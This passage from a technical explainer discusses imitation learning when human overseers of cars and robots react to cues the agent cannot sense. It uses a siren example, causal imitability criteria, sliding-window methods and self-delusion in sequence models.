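| People operating a robot arm remotely | 0% | 18.8% |

The remote operators spent more time watching the gripper, probably because they couldn't feel where it was. The gripper's position was already available from the robot's joints, so their gaze added little useful information. Ishida and colleagues also cite evidence from cognitive science that where people look does not reveal what information they take in. A driver can look at a hospital sign at every junction without using it, or notice a cyclist without looking directly at them.

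A gaze mask cannot capture the sound at the siren junction. A driver who hears a siren may look towards the side street, where the camera shows an empty road, and the training penalty would then direct the policy's attention to that road. If the driver happens to look at the hospital sign, the penalty would strengthen the wrong association. Gaze could still help engineers search for hidden cues, because drivers who often look at an empty side street just before they brake have probably noticed something the car has not detected.

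Gaze can show what an overseer noticed only if it is recorded from the overseer. Pani and Yang (2026), in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, use a separate model to predict human gaze from a robot's camera images, which raised success on one group of simulated tasks from 85.9 to 95.5 per cent. Predicted gaze can help a policy use its images better, but because it comes from those images, it cannot reveal anything an overseer noticed that the images don't show.

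### Marked objects and spoken prompts

Overseers can also point out what matters. In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), people stick small printed markers on important objects before demonstrating a task, then name the objects aloud as they work. The robot's camera tracks the markers. A vision model finds the named objects in each image, and software blacks out everything else.

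The policy first learns from the blacked-out images, and part of its internal representation has to match the markers' positions. A second network then learns to produce the same representation from the full images, so the robot needs neither markers nor speech when it works alone. The software paints the markers out of the training images, because otherwise the policy could learn to depend on them.

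Dai and colleagues justify this with linear regression. Suppose the human's actions U depend on d features:

U = Φθ + ε

Φ contains the features in N examples, θ the weights to learn, and ε random error with variance σ_ε². If the features are independent and each has variance σ_φ², the expected squared error of the estimated weights, added up over the features, is about

dσ_ε² / (Nσ_φ²)

for each dimension of the action. With twice as many features, the robot needs twice as many examples for the same total error. Dai and colleagues claim that the number of examples grows exponentially with d, but their own formula implies this much slower, linear growth.

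The second part of the argument concerns features that occur together. Suppose a bowl always stands at the same distance from the cup that the robot should grasp. Policies that rely on the cup, the bowl, or both equally will fit every demonstration equally well, and will differ only once someone moves the bowl. This ambiguity arises only if the distance is exactly constant. If the bowl's position varies a little on its own, enough data will identify the cup as the relevant object, but it is faster for the overseer to name it.

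In a user study by Dai and colleagues, ten people had five minutes to teach a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine, once with markers and speech and once without. They gave about nine demonstrations with markers and speech and eleven without. Dai and colleagues then trained one policy with the markers and speech and one by plain cloning, each on about seven minutes of pooled data. The policy with markers and speech succeeded in more than 77 per cent of tests, compared with about 40 per cent for plain cloning. Eight of the ten participants had used robots before, so novices might gain less.

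CIVIL assumes that everything the human relies on is in the robot's observations. If a safety driver said "siren" at the junction, the vision model would find nothing to outline, or might outline something unrelated. Engineers could use such failures to look for takeovers prompted by hidden cues. A takeover is a good candidate when the overseer names a cue that no one can find in the agent's data.

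### Written reasons in driving data

Several driving datasets include reasons for the car's actions. An early one, BDD-X (2018), has a small set of explanations written by people. Wayve, a self-driving company, trained the model LINGO-1 (2023) partly on commentary that its drivers spoke as they drove.

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from Nvidia, describes a model that generates a short reason before it plans the car's path. A mix of automatic and human labelling links each driving decision in its training data to its causes. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the model learns to reproduce the labelled reasons, and that the part of the network that plans the path can use the generated text as well as the images. *WorkDrive* (2026) applies the same kind of labelling to roadworks.

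*Alpamayo-R1* reports up to 12 per cent better planning in difficult cases than a version that predicted only paths. In simulation, the car left the road 35 per cent less often and had 25 per cent fewer close encounters. These results are evidence that written reasons can help a policy use its observations. The model's inputs are camera images, the car's recent motion and optional text such as route instructions, so it would still have no information about a siren.

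The Nvidia paper also criticises the reasons in earlier datasets. Some are too vague to determine an action, and others cite irrelevant conditions such as sunny weather. Some refer to events that happened after the decision, because the person or program writing the label had access to the whole clip. At the junction, a labeller who saw only the earlier frames might give the hospital sign as the reason. One who had watched the ambulance cross a few seconds later could correctly write "ambulance approaching", but a policy trained to produce that reason from the earlier frames would have to guess. Engineers should therefore not assume that the car could have observed a reason taken from later footage.

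### Can overseers report their own reasons?

A safety driver can say "I heard a siren", but people sometimes give reasons that did not influence them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had mattered.

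Other psychologists thought this conclusion too sweeping. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that people may sometimes have access to the causes of their behaviour. In 1980, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people report more reliably when they voice what they are attending to during a task than when they explain themselves later. So a driver who says "siren" while braking gives a more reliable report than one who fills in a form that evening after watching the recording, and who may work out a plausible reason from the video.

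Engineers can check these reports on a closed track by playing a siren during a random half of approaches. If the siren makes drivers brake more often but they rarely mention it, their stated reasons are incomplete. If they mention sirens when none was playing, some of their stated reasons are invented.

The reasons overseers record can improve an estimate of risk even if some are wrong. Suppose overseers correctly attribute 90 of the 135 takeovers at the invented junction to sirens, and track tests show that proceeding despite a siren causes a collision half the time. Those 90 takeovers then prevented about 45 collisions. Adding the 5 that occurred gives the correct risk of 5 per cent for a car that always proceeds. If the overseers also wrongly attributed 15 of the 45 needless stops to sirens, the estimate would be 5.75 per cent, still far closer to the correct risk than the 0.58 per cent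 in the log.

### Supplying the missing variable as an input

Some hidden cues are easy to give to the agent. When a driver reaches a junction, the camera image doesn't show which way the driver intends to turn. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (Codevilla, Müller and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier self-driving system that could only follow a road, so the human had to take control for every turn and lane change.

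A policy trained on such turns without the route can learn something no driver would do. If half the drivers steer 30 degrees left at a fork and half steer 30 degrees right, a policy trained to minimise squared error steers straight ahead. Codevilla and colleagues therefore write the human's action as E(o, h), where h contains the person's goals and knowledge, and give the policy a command c that conveys the relevant part of h. Training minimises

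Σ_i ℓ(F(o_i, c_i), a_i)

where F is the policy and ℓ the error in predicting the human's action a. During training the human driver provides the command, for example "turn right at the next intersection". When the car drives itself, the command comes from a passenger or a navigation system.

*Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning and Command Augmentation* (Wang, Ścibior and Wood, 2019) states that networks often ignore a command that is only one input among many. To prevent this, Codevilla and colleagues give the network a separate final stage for each command. The command selects which stage controls the car, so the network cannot ignore it.

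In the siren example, the input would be whether a siren is audible. A clone that receives this input correctly in both training and use learns to stop in 90 per cent of approaches with a siren and 5 per cent of those without. It then matches the overseer's results, or does better if it always takes its most probable action.

The input has to record the siren before the driver reacts. If drivers pressed a button after they started to brake, it would be another trace of the takeover, like the dashboard icon in the earlier example. The car also has to get the same information when it drives alone, for example from a microphone or a message from the ambulance service. Suppose the safety driver presses a "siren" button correctly throughout training, but no one is there to press it in the finished car. The car then treats every approach as quiet and stops in only 5 per cent of approaches. It collides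 in 4.75 per cent, compared with 4.3 per cent for the clone that never had a siren input.

### Limiting the overseer to the agent's view

Engineers can instead remove the overseer's extra information. They can put the overseer in another room with only the car's camera feed, or in a headset that shows what a robot's camera records, so that the overseer can no longer react to a siren.

This removes the bias from the log. Suppose the hypothetical overseer cannot hear the siren and stops the car in 5 per cent of approaches, whether or not a siren is sounding. The car proceeds in the other 950 of 1,000 approaches and collides in an average of 47.5 of them, which is the correct rate of 5 per cent. A clone of this overseer would also perform as well as the overseer, because both have the same information.

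But the overseer now prevents very few collisions, and 47.5 occur per 1,000 approaches, compared with 5 when the overseer can hear. A restricted overseer would be too dangerous on a public road, so engineers should use this design in a simulator or keep a second person in the car who can hear and take control. If that person takes over, the log again contains a correction with a cause the agent cannot observe, and engineers should store that correction separately.

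Working remotely can also make a task harder. In Ishida and colleagues' experiment, operators of the remote arm had no sense of touch and watched from a distance, although they were not limited to the robot's camera. Demonstrations with the remote arm took about five to six times as long as those with bare hands, judging by the frame intervals chosen to match their lengths. The arm itself caused part of that delay.

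In another part of the experiment, eight people used their own hands but saw the scene directly, through a headset with a first-person view, or through a headset with an overhead view. Their reported workload differed significantly between all three views. With the overhead view, they looked at their hands more and at the objects less than with the first-person view. A matched view can therefore change how people do the task as well as what they know.

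The operator's and the policy's views are also difficult to match exactly. Chuang and colleagues' operators saw the robot's camera images in stereo, which gave them depth, but the policy received only the left image. An operator who remembers where an object was a minute ago also has information that a policy receiving only the current frame lacks.

### What a training-only signal can change

The table compares four clones at the junction, all of which choose actions at random according to the probabilities they learned.

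| Training data | Collisions | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|
| Camera view only | 4.3% | 12.2% |
| Siren button in training, always off in use | 4.75% | 4.5% |
| Overseer limited to the camera view | 4.75% | 4.5% |
| Siren recorded correctly in training and in use | 0.5% | 4.5% |

Only the last clone can stop for the right approaches, because the finished car can't use a training-only signal to detect whether there is a siren at a particular junction. A clone can still learn to ignore the hospital sign from gaze, markers and reasons that are available only in training, which would roughly halve its needless stops in a city with a sign at every junction. Reasons can also correct the estimated risk. With the earlier penalties, that correction would change the car's decision from always proceeding to always stopping.

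### A proposed minimal takeover record

The following record is a proposal, not an existing standard. It would add these fields to the five entries in the mixed control log:

| Field | Siren scene |
|---|---|
| Times of the overseer's first movement and of the takeover | Foot leaves its rest at 14:03:07.2, brake at 14:03:08.0 |
| The cue in the overseer's own words, or "don't know" | "Siren, left" |
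| How the overseer noticed it | Heard it |
| When the overseer gave the reason | 3 seconds after braking, before any replay |
| Recordings that the policy did not receive | Sound from 30 seconds before to 30 seconds after |
| Engineer's check of where the cue appears | In the sound recording, but not in the policy's inputs |
| Whether the agent will have the signal in use | Not without a microphone |
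| Overseer and software version | Driver 12, version 4.1 |

The overseer only has to say a few words, and only once the car is safe. "Don't know" should be an acceptable answer, since pressure to give a reason encourages people to invent one. Engineers should keep the overseer's original words even if they later categorize them, because a label such as "emergency" doesn't record whether the driver heard or saw the ambulance. They should leave the reason out of the policy's inputs unless the last check shows that the agent will have the same information when deployed.

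The log should also include some record of approaches without a takeover. In the invented example, ten of these involved a siren. The overseer may have missed it, and engineers could not then learn of it by asking the overseer afterwards. With continuous sound recording, engineers could find those ten approaches, which they need to compare what happens with and without a takeover when there is a siren.

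## When behaviour driven by unseen information can be imitated

Even a complete takeover record may include a cue that the finished agent cannot sense. Zhang and colleagues worked out when a policy can still match a human who had such extra information. In their opening example, drones film highway traffic from above, so the recordings contain the cars' speeds and positions but not their tail lights, which drivers also respond to.

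To keep the sums simple, every variable is 0 or 1. Z stands for the recorded speeds and positions, U for an unrecorded influence, L for the tail light of the car in front, X for the driver's action and Y for the outcome, where 1 is good. The symbol ⊕ means exclusive or, and ¬ swaps 0 and 1. Z and U are independent and take each value half the time. The rest follows from three rules:

L = Z ⊕ U

X = Z ⊕ ¬L

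Y = X ⊕ Z ⊕ L

| Z | U | Tail light L | Driver's action X | Outcome Y | Outcome of the other action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The driver always scores 1. For each value of Z, the driver chooses 1 in one case and 0 in the other, so an exact clone of P(x | z) chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability. Replacing L with Z ⊕ U in the last rule gives Y = X ⊕ U. The clone's choice is independent of U, so it scores 0.5 on average. So does every other policy that uses only Z, because Z contains no information about U.

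### Imitability and the value of a policy

Suppose engineers know the causal diagram but not how strong its effects are or what form they take. Zhang and colleagues call the human's performance imitable if the engineers can compute, from the recorded data, a policy π that uses only the agent's inputs and satisfies

P(y | do(π)) = P(y)

in every model consistent with the diagram. Here P(y) is the distribution of outcomes when the human acts.

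An expert's performance can be imitable even when its value is not identifiable, meaning that the diagram and the data do not determine that value. Suppose a taxi company records its drivers' choices but not their passengers' ratings, and no unrecorded factor affects both. A policy that copies the drivers will earn the same ratings, although nobody can work out those ratings from the log.

Conversely, the value of every policy available to the agent can be identifiable even though none of them matches the human. In a variation on another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the human's action X copies a hidden variable U, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A recorded variable W then matches X 90 per cent of the time, whatever U is, and the outcome is Y = U ⊕ ¬W. Y is 1 exactly when W equals U, so the human scores 0.9 on average. If the log includes W and Y, an analyst who knows the diagram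 can calculate that every policy without access to U scores 0.5.

### The imitation backdoor criterion

Zhang and colleagues give a test for imitability that needs only the diagram. They call it the π-backdoor criterion. A set Z of the agent's inputs passes if

(Y ⊥ X | Z) in the diagram without the arrows that leave X

Removing those arrows disconnects the action from its effects, so any path that still connects it to the outcome must run through something that influenced the action. The set Z passes if comparing only cases with the same Z blocks all such paths. Zhang and colleagues prove that the human's performance is imitable if and only if some set passes, and that the policy to use is then P(x | z).

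To see why passing is enough, write out the outcomes of a policy that uses Z:

P(y | do(π)) = Σ P(z) π(x | z) P(y | do(x), z)

where the sum runs over all values of x and z. If Z passes, then P(y | do(x), z) equals P(y | x, z), because among cases with the same z nothing that affects the outcome also steered the human towards x. Copying the human's frequencies then turns the right-hand side into Σ P(z) P(x | z) P(y | x, z), which is P(y).

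The criterion is also necessary, because imitability must hold in every model that fits the diagram. It fails if no policy matches the human in one such model, or if two such models produce the same data but need different policies. The three rules of the highway example form a model in which no policy matches the human. Zhang and colleagues prove that the performance is not imitable whenever every set leaves a path open.

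In the highway diagram, the tail light affects both the driver and the outcome, so the path X ← L → Y stays open whether or not the agent conditions on Z. If the tail light affected the outcome only through the driver's action, there would be no arrow from L to Y. The set {Z} would then satisfy the criterion, and cloning the driver from speeds and positions would work.

Giving the imitator an extra input can make imitation fail. In a test based on real highway recordings, Zhang and colleagues added as an input the braking of a car on the left, W, which responded to the tail light, L, and to the weather. The weather also affected the outcome, Y. Because two arrows meet at W, using it opens the path X ← L → W ← weather → Y. The policy that used only Z produced almost the same distribution of outcomes as the driver, with a distance of 0.0018, where 0 means identical. For the policy that also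 used W, the distance was 0.2937.

Engineers don't have to try every set of inputs. Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023) prove in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* that it is enough to check the set of all available inputs that influence the action or the outcome, directly or through other variables. If that set fails, every set fails. The left-hand car's braking influences neither the action nor the outcome, so it isn't in the set.

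### The siren in a takeover log

In the siren diagram, the path braking ← siren → collision has to be blocked, and only the siren could block it. The camera view and the hospital sign are available, but comparing approaches with the same view and sign leaves the path open, so the overseer's performance is not imitable.

The figures in the invented log show why no calculation can get around this. The overseer stopped the car in 13.5 per cent of approaches, and collisions followed in 0.58 per cent of the others. At least two explanations fit:

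| | Overseer hears sirens | Overseer stops at random |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate if the car always proceeds | 5% | 0.58% |
| Overseer's collision rate | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Share of approaches in which a camera-only policy must stop to match it | 90% | 13.5% |

Both produce the same log, but they need different policies. If stops are penalised too, no camera-only policy matches the overseer who hears sirens. With the penalties used earlier, that overseer averages a penalty of 0.635 per approach, while the best camera-only policy, which always stops, averages 1.

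If nervousness is the only hidden influence, the criterion is met, because the causal diagram has no arrow from nervousness to the collision. If sirens are still dangerous but the overseer stops at random in 13.5 per cent of approaches, the overseer and the clone both have a collision rate of 4.3 per cent.

A policy can perform well even when the criterion fails. The siren detector described earlier makes some mistakes, and the driver responds to the siren rather than the detector, so part of the path stays open and the criterion fails. Yet the clone that used the detector and took its most probable action had fewer collisions and needless stops than the overseer. The criterion tests whether a policy is guaranteed to match the overseer's behaviour, and engineers may be satisfied with a policy that performs well without that guarantee.

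In a log where the agent and the human both control the car, the action X is whatever the car did, so the diagram must also include the agent's proposed action and the human's takeover. The proposed action adds no hidden path if the new policy receives every input the old one used.

### What particular data can add

A log rules out many of the models that fit a diagram. Zhang and colleagues call a performance practically imitable if one policy works in all the models that remain. Their example has three independent hidden causes:

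X = U_X ⊕ U_Y

W = X ⊕ U_W

Y = W ⊕ U_Y

U_X and U_Y are each 1 with probability 0.9, and U_W is 1 with probability 0.1. The human's outcome simplifies to U_X ⊕ U_W, which is 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A policy that always chooses 0 has the outcome U_W ⊕ U_Y, which is also 1 with probability 0.82, while a policy that always chooses 1 scores 0.18. The diagram fails the criterion because U_Y affects both the action and the outcome, but always choosing 0 still matches the human's score. The clone chooses 0 in 82 per cent of cases and scores only 0.70.

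An analyst can find these values without observing the hidden causes. The front-door formula needs only X, W and Y:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_w P(w | x) Σ_x′ P(y | w, x′) P(x′)

Imitation works here because the action affects the outcome only through W, and because no hidden variable affects both W and the action, or both W and the outcome. If U_X were 1 with probability 0.7, the human would score 0.66, and a policy that chose 0 three quarters of the time would match that. Mixing the two actions can produce any score from 0.18 to 0.82, but none outside that range. In the earlier example, where W matches X 90 per cent of the time, both actions score 0.5, so no mixture reaches the human's score of 0.9.

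When the log omits the outcome, a recorded variable can sometimes replace it. The action's whole effect on the outcome must pass through this variable, and the policy must reproduce the variable's distribution. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a synthetic problem in which one variable, W, was an image of a handwritten 0 or 1. The distance between their policy's outcomes and the expert's was 0.0634, compared with 0.1900 for a behavioural clone.

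Deceleration is hard to use as W in the junction example, even though braking prevents a collision mainly by slowing the car. The formula compares cases with the same deceleration and different braking, so engineers would need approaches to the junction in which the driver braked but the car hardly slowed, or in which it slowed without braking, for reasons unrelated to the risk of a collision. Braking also switches on the brake lights, which may warn other drivers, so not all of its effect passes through deceleration.

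### Several actions in a row

Kumor and colleagues extend the criterion to tasks with several actions. Their car-horn example has only one action, and the single-action criterion explains both versions. With cameras on every side, the set of variables for traffic ahead, behind and beside the car satisfies the criterion. Without side cameras, the path action ← horn ← side traffic → outcome stays open, so the criterion fails.

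With two actions, a mistake in the first can make the second useless. In one of Kumor and colleagues' examples, U₁ and U₂ are hidden coin tosses. The expert's first action is X₁ = U₁. A recorded variable Z = U₁ ⊕ U₂ then appears, and the second action is X₂ = Z. The outcome is

Y = ¬(X₁ ⊕ X₂ ⊕ U₂)

For the expert, every hidden variable appears twice and cancels, so Y is always 1. An imitator has to choose the first action without knowing U₁, and without U₁ it can't infer U₂ from Z afterwards, so it scores 0.5 whatever it does. The diagram still satisfies the older sequential backdoor criterion, which researchers use to estimate the effects of a series of actions.

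Kumor and colleagues' version starts from the last action and works backwards. At each action X_i, the engineers redraw the diagram so that all later actions come from the policy, with arrows only from the inputs the policy will use. The action then has to meet one of two conditions:

1. A set of earlier inputs passes the single-action criterion in the redrawn diagram.
2. The action no longer influences the outcome in the redrawn diagram.

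In the example, the second action passes if the policy uses Z. The first action then fails, because U₁ influences both X₁ and Z, Z now determines X₂, and X₂ affects the outcome. The policy cannot use Z to choose the first action, because Z appears only afterwards.

The second condition covers mistakes that a later action makes harmless. Suppose a driver hears about roadworks on the radio and changes lane early. A car without a radio stays in the closed lane until it reaches a warning sign. If the car then chooses its lane from the sign alone, and nothing else depended on the early lane change, the car ends up where the driver did.

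### Conditions under which the cue does not matter

A hidden cue may affect the human only in some situations. Jamshidi and colleagues describe a driver whose speed depends on a speed limit that the data omit. The limit also affects how good a given speed is, so an imitator cannot generally match the driver's performance. In heavy traffic, however, the driver follows the other cars whatever the limit is, so an imitator can match the driver.

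Jamshidi and colleagues prove that the whole task is imitable only if the criterion passes in every context and that, under a further assumption about the diagram, passing in every context is also sufficient. Without contexts, the calculation takes one check, but with them the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. There are at most 2 to the power of the number of arrows different diagrams to check, so a diagram with 10 arrows gives at most 1,024.

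For a safety driver, the colour of the traffic light could serve as the context. The driver stops at a red light whether or not there is a siren, so engineers could clone that behaviour. At a green light, what the driver does still depends on the siren, so engineers would need another method or another sensor.

### A compass misled by wind

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) applies the criterion to much longer tasks. In one of its smaller examples, which can be solved by hand, a robot chooses between an exposed route, which succeeds only in calm weather, and a sheltered one, which succeeds three quarters of the time. During the demonstrations the wind blows a quarter of the time, so the two routes succeed equally often. The expert takes whichever route it happens to face, which is the sheltered one in two thirds of runs.

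The imitator cannot observe which way the expert faced, but it has a compass that is right in calm weather and wrong in wind. Because the compass is right three quarters of the time, it helps to predict the expert's choice. But a robot that follows the compass takes the exposed route in two thirds of windy runs, compared with one third for the expert. The table gives the success rates, including those for when the wind later blows three quarters of the time.

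| Policy | Wind as in the demonstrations | More wind |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 75.0% | 58.3% |
| Clone without the compass, sampling its actions | 75.0% | 58.3% |
| Clone without the compass, most probable action | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Clone with the compass, sampling its actions | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| Clone with the compass, most probable action | 68.8% | 39.6% |

Giving some demonstrations more weight than others does not help. Tagor and colleagues prove that the compass-following clone has the lowest error for each compass reading, so it has the lowest error however the readings are weighted. Spencer and colleagues' remedy for feedback reweights the demonstrations, so it would leave this clone unchanged.

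The full experiments use a four-legged robot and a humanoid in simulated mazes. For the four-legged robot, the expert can observe the body's orientation, while the imitator gets a compass that responds to both orientation and wind. The compass affects nothing, so the imitator loses no causal information by ignoring it. Using it opens the path outcome ← wind → compass ← orientation → action. The humanoid has a vibration sensor that earth tremors disturb similarly.

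These tasks last 1,000 or 2,000 steps. The sets of inputs that Kumor and colleagues' method requires grow with every step, and computing them for 2,000 steps took more than four hours. Tagor and colleagues instead run the calculation on a short stretch of k + 1 steps, which takes a few seconds, and reuse the result throughout, so the policy always receives the chosen variables from the last k steps. They used k = 10 for the four-legged robot and k = 2 for the humanoid.

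The sliding window is correct only if the causal structure is the same at every step and no relevant influence reaches back more than k steps. In the March 2026 version of the paper, Tagor and colleagues assumed only that no single arrow spans more than k steps. The July version adopts a stronger assumption after giving a counterexample in which a chain of hidden influences, each one step long, reaches outside the window. When the overseer is a human driver, hearing a faint siren may keep them alert for a minute, which is 300 steps at five steps a second.

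Tagor and colleagues combine the window with two existing imitation methods that also let the robot practise in the simulator. SQIL rewards the robot for behaving as the expert did, and IQ-Learn infers a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour. The causal versions differ only in their inputs. These are the success rates after the behaviour of the wind and tremors changed:

| Task | Expert | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn | Causal cloning | Best non-causal method |
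|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 87.6% | 90.7% | 84.3% | 77.9% | 0% |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 55.9% | 45.0% | 58.9% | 39.8% | 0% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8% | 24.7% | 19.1% | 10.4% | 5.4% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0% | 8.0% | 3.0% | 8.0% | 5.0% |

The March version reports that, on average, causal SQIL achieved 91.4 per cent of the expert's success rate and causal IQ-Learn 89.7 per cent, compared with 0 to 5.6 per cent for the four non-causal methods. These figures match each method's average success rate divided by the expert's average, so the easier mazes count most. In the humanoid's large maze, even the expert usually failed, and plain cloning did about as well as the causal methods.

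The non-causal methods failed because conditions changed. When the wind behaved as it had in the demonstrations, their returns were nearly the same as those of the causal methods, so a test under those conditions would not have revealed the problem. The size of the disturbance also affected the results. When Tagor and colleagues reduced the wind's effect on the compass to 15 per cent of its full strength, three of the four non-causal methods succeeded about 80 per cent of the time in the medium maze, close to the causal methods' 77 to 87 per cent.

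Tagor and colleagues designed these tasks themselves and gave the causal methods the correct diagram, which identifies the compass as misleading. The other methods lacked this information. Supplying the diagram is much like covering the dashboard light before training. The comparison is good evidence that leaving out the right input matters in long tasks, but weaker evidence about hidden cues, because the robot's orientation stays hidden and the strict condition for imitability fails. Tagor and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the remaining inputs are informative enough for an approximate match.

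### Who could draw the overseer's diagram?

Tagor and colleagues know their diagram because they wrote the simulator. When the overseer is human, engineers can supply only the part of the diagram that describes the machine, because they don't know everything the overseer perceives. They do know which signals the policy receives, what the agent's own action depends on, and that a dashboard icon lights up only after a takeover.

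Overseers can name cues they respond to, and safety drivers' instructions may list others. People can be wrong about what influenced them, so engineers should check important cues with closed-track experiments like the siren test described earlier. Jamshidi and colleagues note that data can reveal some, but not all, of the contexts in which an influence disappears.

Showing that a diagram fails is much easier than showing that it passes. A diagram fails if even one credible cue affects both the takeover and the danger. A pass depends on arrows being absent, so someone has to claim that the diagram leaves out no such cue. With correct hazard labels, ExpertTest can refute that claim but cannot confirm it, because a cue may be too rare for the test to detect.

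Diagrams may also differ between overseers. A driver who lives nearby knows when the school closes, and a driver with poor hearing may miss most sirens. A diagram based on interviews with one of them could omit a cue that the other uses.

Engineers who disagree about a few arrows can check every version of the diagram. Five disputed arrows give 32 versions, and each needs only one check if there is a single action and no context. If all versions pass, the disagreement doesn't matter for imitation. If some fail, the engineers know which arrows to investigate. They could also use methods that don't need a full diagram, which either treat the agent's history as evidence about the hidden cue or only bound the possible error.

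## Inferring the hidden cue from history and separating it from noise

Some hidden cues last for a whole drive. A safety driver can feel through the pedals that the road is slippery, while the car may have no sensor for grip. But after braking a few times, the car has a record of how hard it braked and how much it slowed. A policy that receives this history can work out roughly what the driver felt. *Causal confounds in sequential decision making* (Swamy, 2022) gives the similar example of a stop sign that a car's sensors miss. If all the other cars slow down for a few moments, the car can infer that it should slow down too.

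Kumor and colleagues extended the test for imitability to several actions. The slippery road example fails this test because grip affects both the driver's first braking and the risk of a skid. But a policy that matches the driver after a few seconds may still be good enough.

### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

The obvious approach is to clone the driver with a sequence model, which predicts each action from all the observations and actions before it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can go wrong, using an example in which one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box, and the expert is told which one. In recordings, the expert therefore opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. A model that learns these patterns and then has to choose a box itself will choose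 at random but predict a prize with certainty, although the correct probability is one half.

Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. Let u be the hidden cue, a an action and o the observation that follows. A model of the expert's recordings combines them as

P(u | a, o) ∝ P(u) P(a | u) P(o | u, a)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The factor P(a | u) belongs there when the expert chose the action, because the expert's choice depended on u. When the agent chose the action without access to u, the choice contains no information about u, and the factor has to go:

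P(u | do(a), o) ∝ P(u) P(o | u, a)

An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect. Suppose half of all drives are on slippery roads. The driver brakes gently 90 per cent of the time on a slippery road and 10 per cent of the time on a dry one, and otherwise brakes normally. After each braking, a wheel sensor reports a slip with probability 0.7 on a slippery road and 0.3 on a dry one. The agent starts on a slippery road without any information about the surface and happens to brake normally. The table gives the probability the agent should assign to the road being slippery, and the probability it gets if it treats its own braking as the driver's.

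| What has happened | Own braking treated as the driver's | Own braking treated as do(a) |
|---|---|---|
| One normal braking, one slip report | 21% | 70% |
| Three normal brakings, three slip reports | 1.7% | 93% |

Under the first rule, the agent becomes more certain that the road is dry as evidence of ice builds up, because each normal braking divides the odds of a slippery road by 9, while each slip report multiplies them by only 7/3. The first rule would be correct for someone watching the driver, since a driver who keeps braking normally has probably felt good grip.

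Ortega and colleagues demonstrate the problem on a game with five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert plays the best arm 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. They ran two agents three times each, for twenty rounds per run. The agent that treated its own actions as the expert's settled on a wrong arm in two runs, while the agent that used do(a) ended up mostly playing the best arm in all three. Three runs are only an illustration, but arithmetic explains why the first agent can settle on a wrong arm. Each time it plays an arm, it judges that arm six times as likely to be the best, relative to any other arm, and a failure to pay cuts this only to a third. Even an arm that never pays therefore looks twice as likely to be the best after every attempt.

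### Asking the overseer about the agent's own drives

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies hidden cues that stay fixed throughout an episode. In its version of the slot-machine game, the learner never observes the payouts, only a signal of whether each choice was right, which is sometimes wrong. The experiments covered a wide range of settings, each run for 2,000 steps. A learner that treated its own actions as the expert's matched the expert in some settings, but in others it repeated its first choice throughout and was right only one time in five. A small change in how often the expert or the signal erred could switch it from success to failure. The learner that used do(a) matched the expert in every setting except the one where the signal was purely random.

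The first learner succeeded more easily when the expert was more careless. This learner mistakenly treats its own actions as evidence about the hidden cue, as if the expert had chosen them. The actions of an expert who often errs are weaker evidence about the cue, so the mistake misleads the learner less.

The agent can learn the correct rule through training, without anyone writing down the probabilities. The agent drives, and at each step the overseer says what they would have done. The training loss depends on the probability the agent gave to the overseer's answer, while the agent's own action goes into the history. Because the agent chose its actions without seeing the cue, the network learns not to treat them as evidence about it. DAgger, the labelling method that de Haan and colleagues used for comparison, works in much the same way. Ortega and colleagues point out that DAgger's advantage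 over cloning shrinks when the student observes everything and can predict the expert exactly. When a cue is hidden, the expert's answers on the agent's own trajectories remain necessary however much data there is.

Recorded demonstrations cannot replace these answers. If a recording begins with gentle braking but the agent in training brakes normally, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Engineers could switch to one that begins with normal braking, but it may come from a dry road. A larger collection doesn't help, because the recordings don't show which drives had the same grip. To learn from them, engineers have to add assumptions about the hidden cue.

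Querying the overseer removes the problem under these conditions:

- The overseer still has the cue when answering. A driver in the car can feel the road, but a person labelling the video later cannot.
- The agent's observations eventually reveal the cue.
- The agent can recover from its early mistakes.
- The episode is long enough for those mistakes to matter little on average.

Swamy and colleagues prove that a learner's average shortfall per step then shrinks to zero as episodes get longer, provided its error in matching the expert does too. If some error remains, their bound on the shortfall is that error multiplied by the reward lost in recovering from a mistake. For cloning, the bound adds up errors over the whole episode, so early mistakes can permanently affect it. They prove similar results for methods in which the agent practises in an environment and learns to match the expert's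 overall behaviour, without needing anyone to answer questions.

They also tested cloning and DAgger on two simulated robots. For a running robot, the expert had the target speed, while the learner observed only whether it was going too fast or too slow. For a four-legged robot, the learner received the target only at step 200. Giving the clones the last five steps of history made them perform worse on both robots. DAgger showed no such sharp decline, and it eventually predicted the expert's actions better with history than without it.

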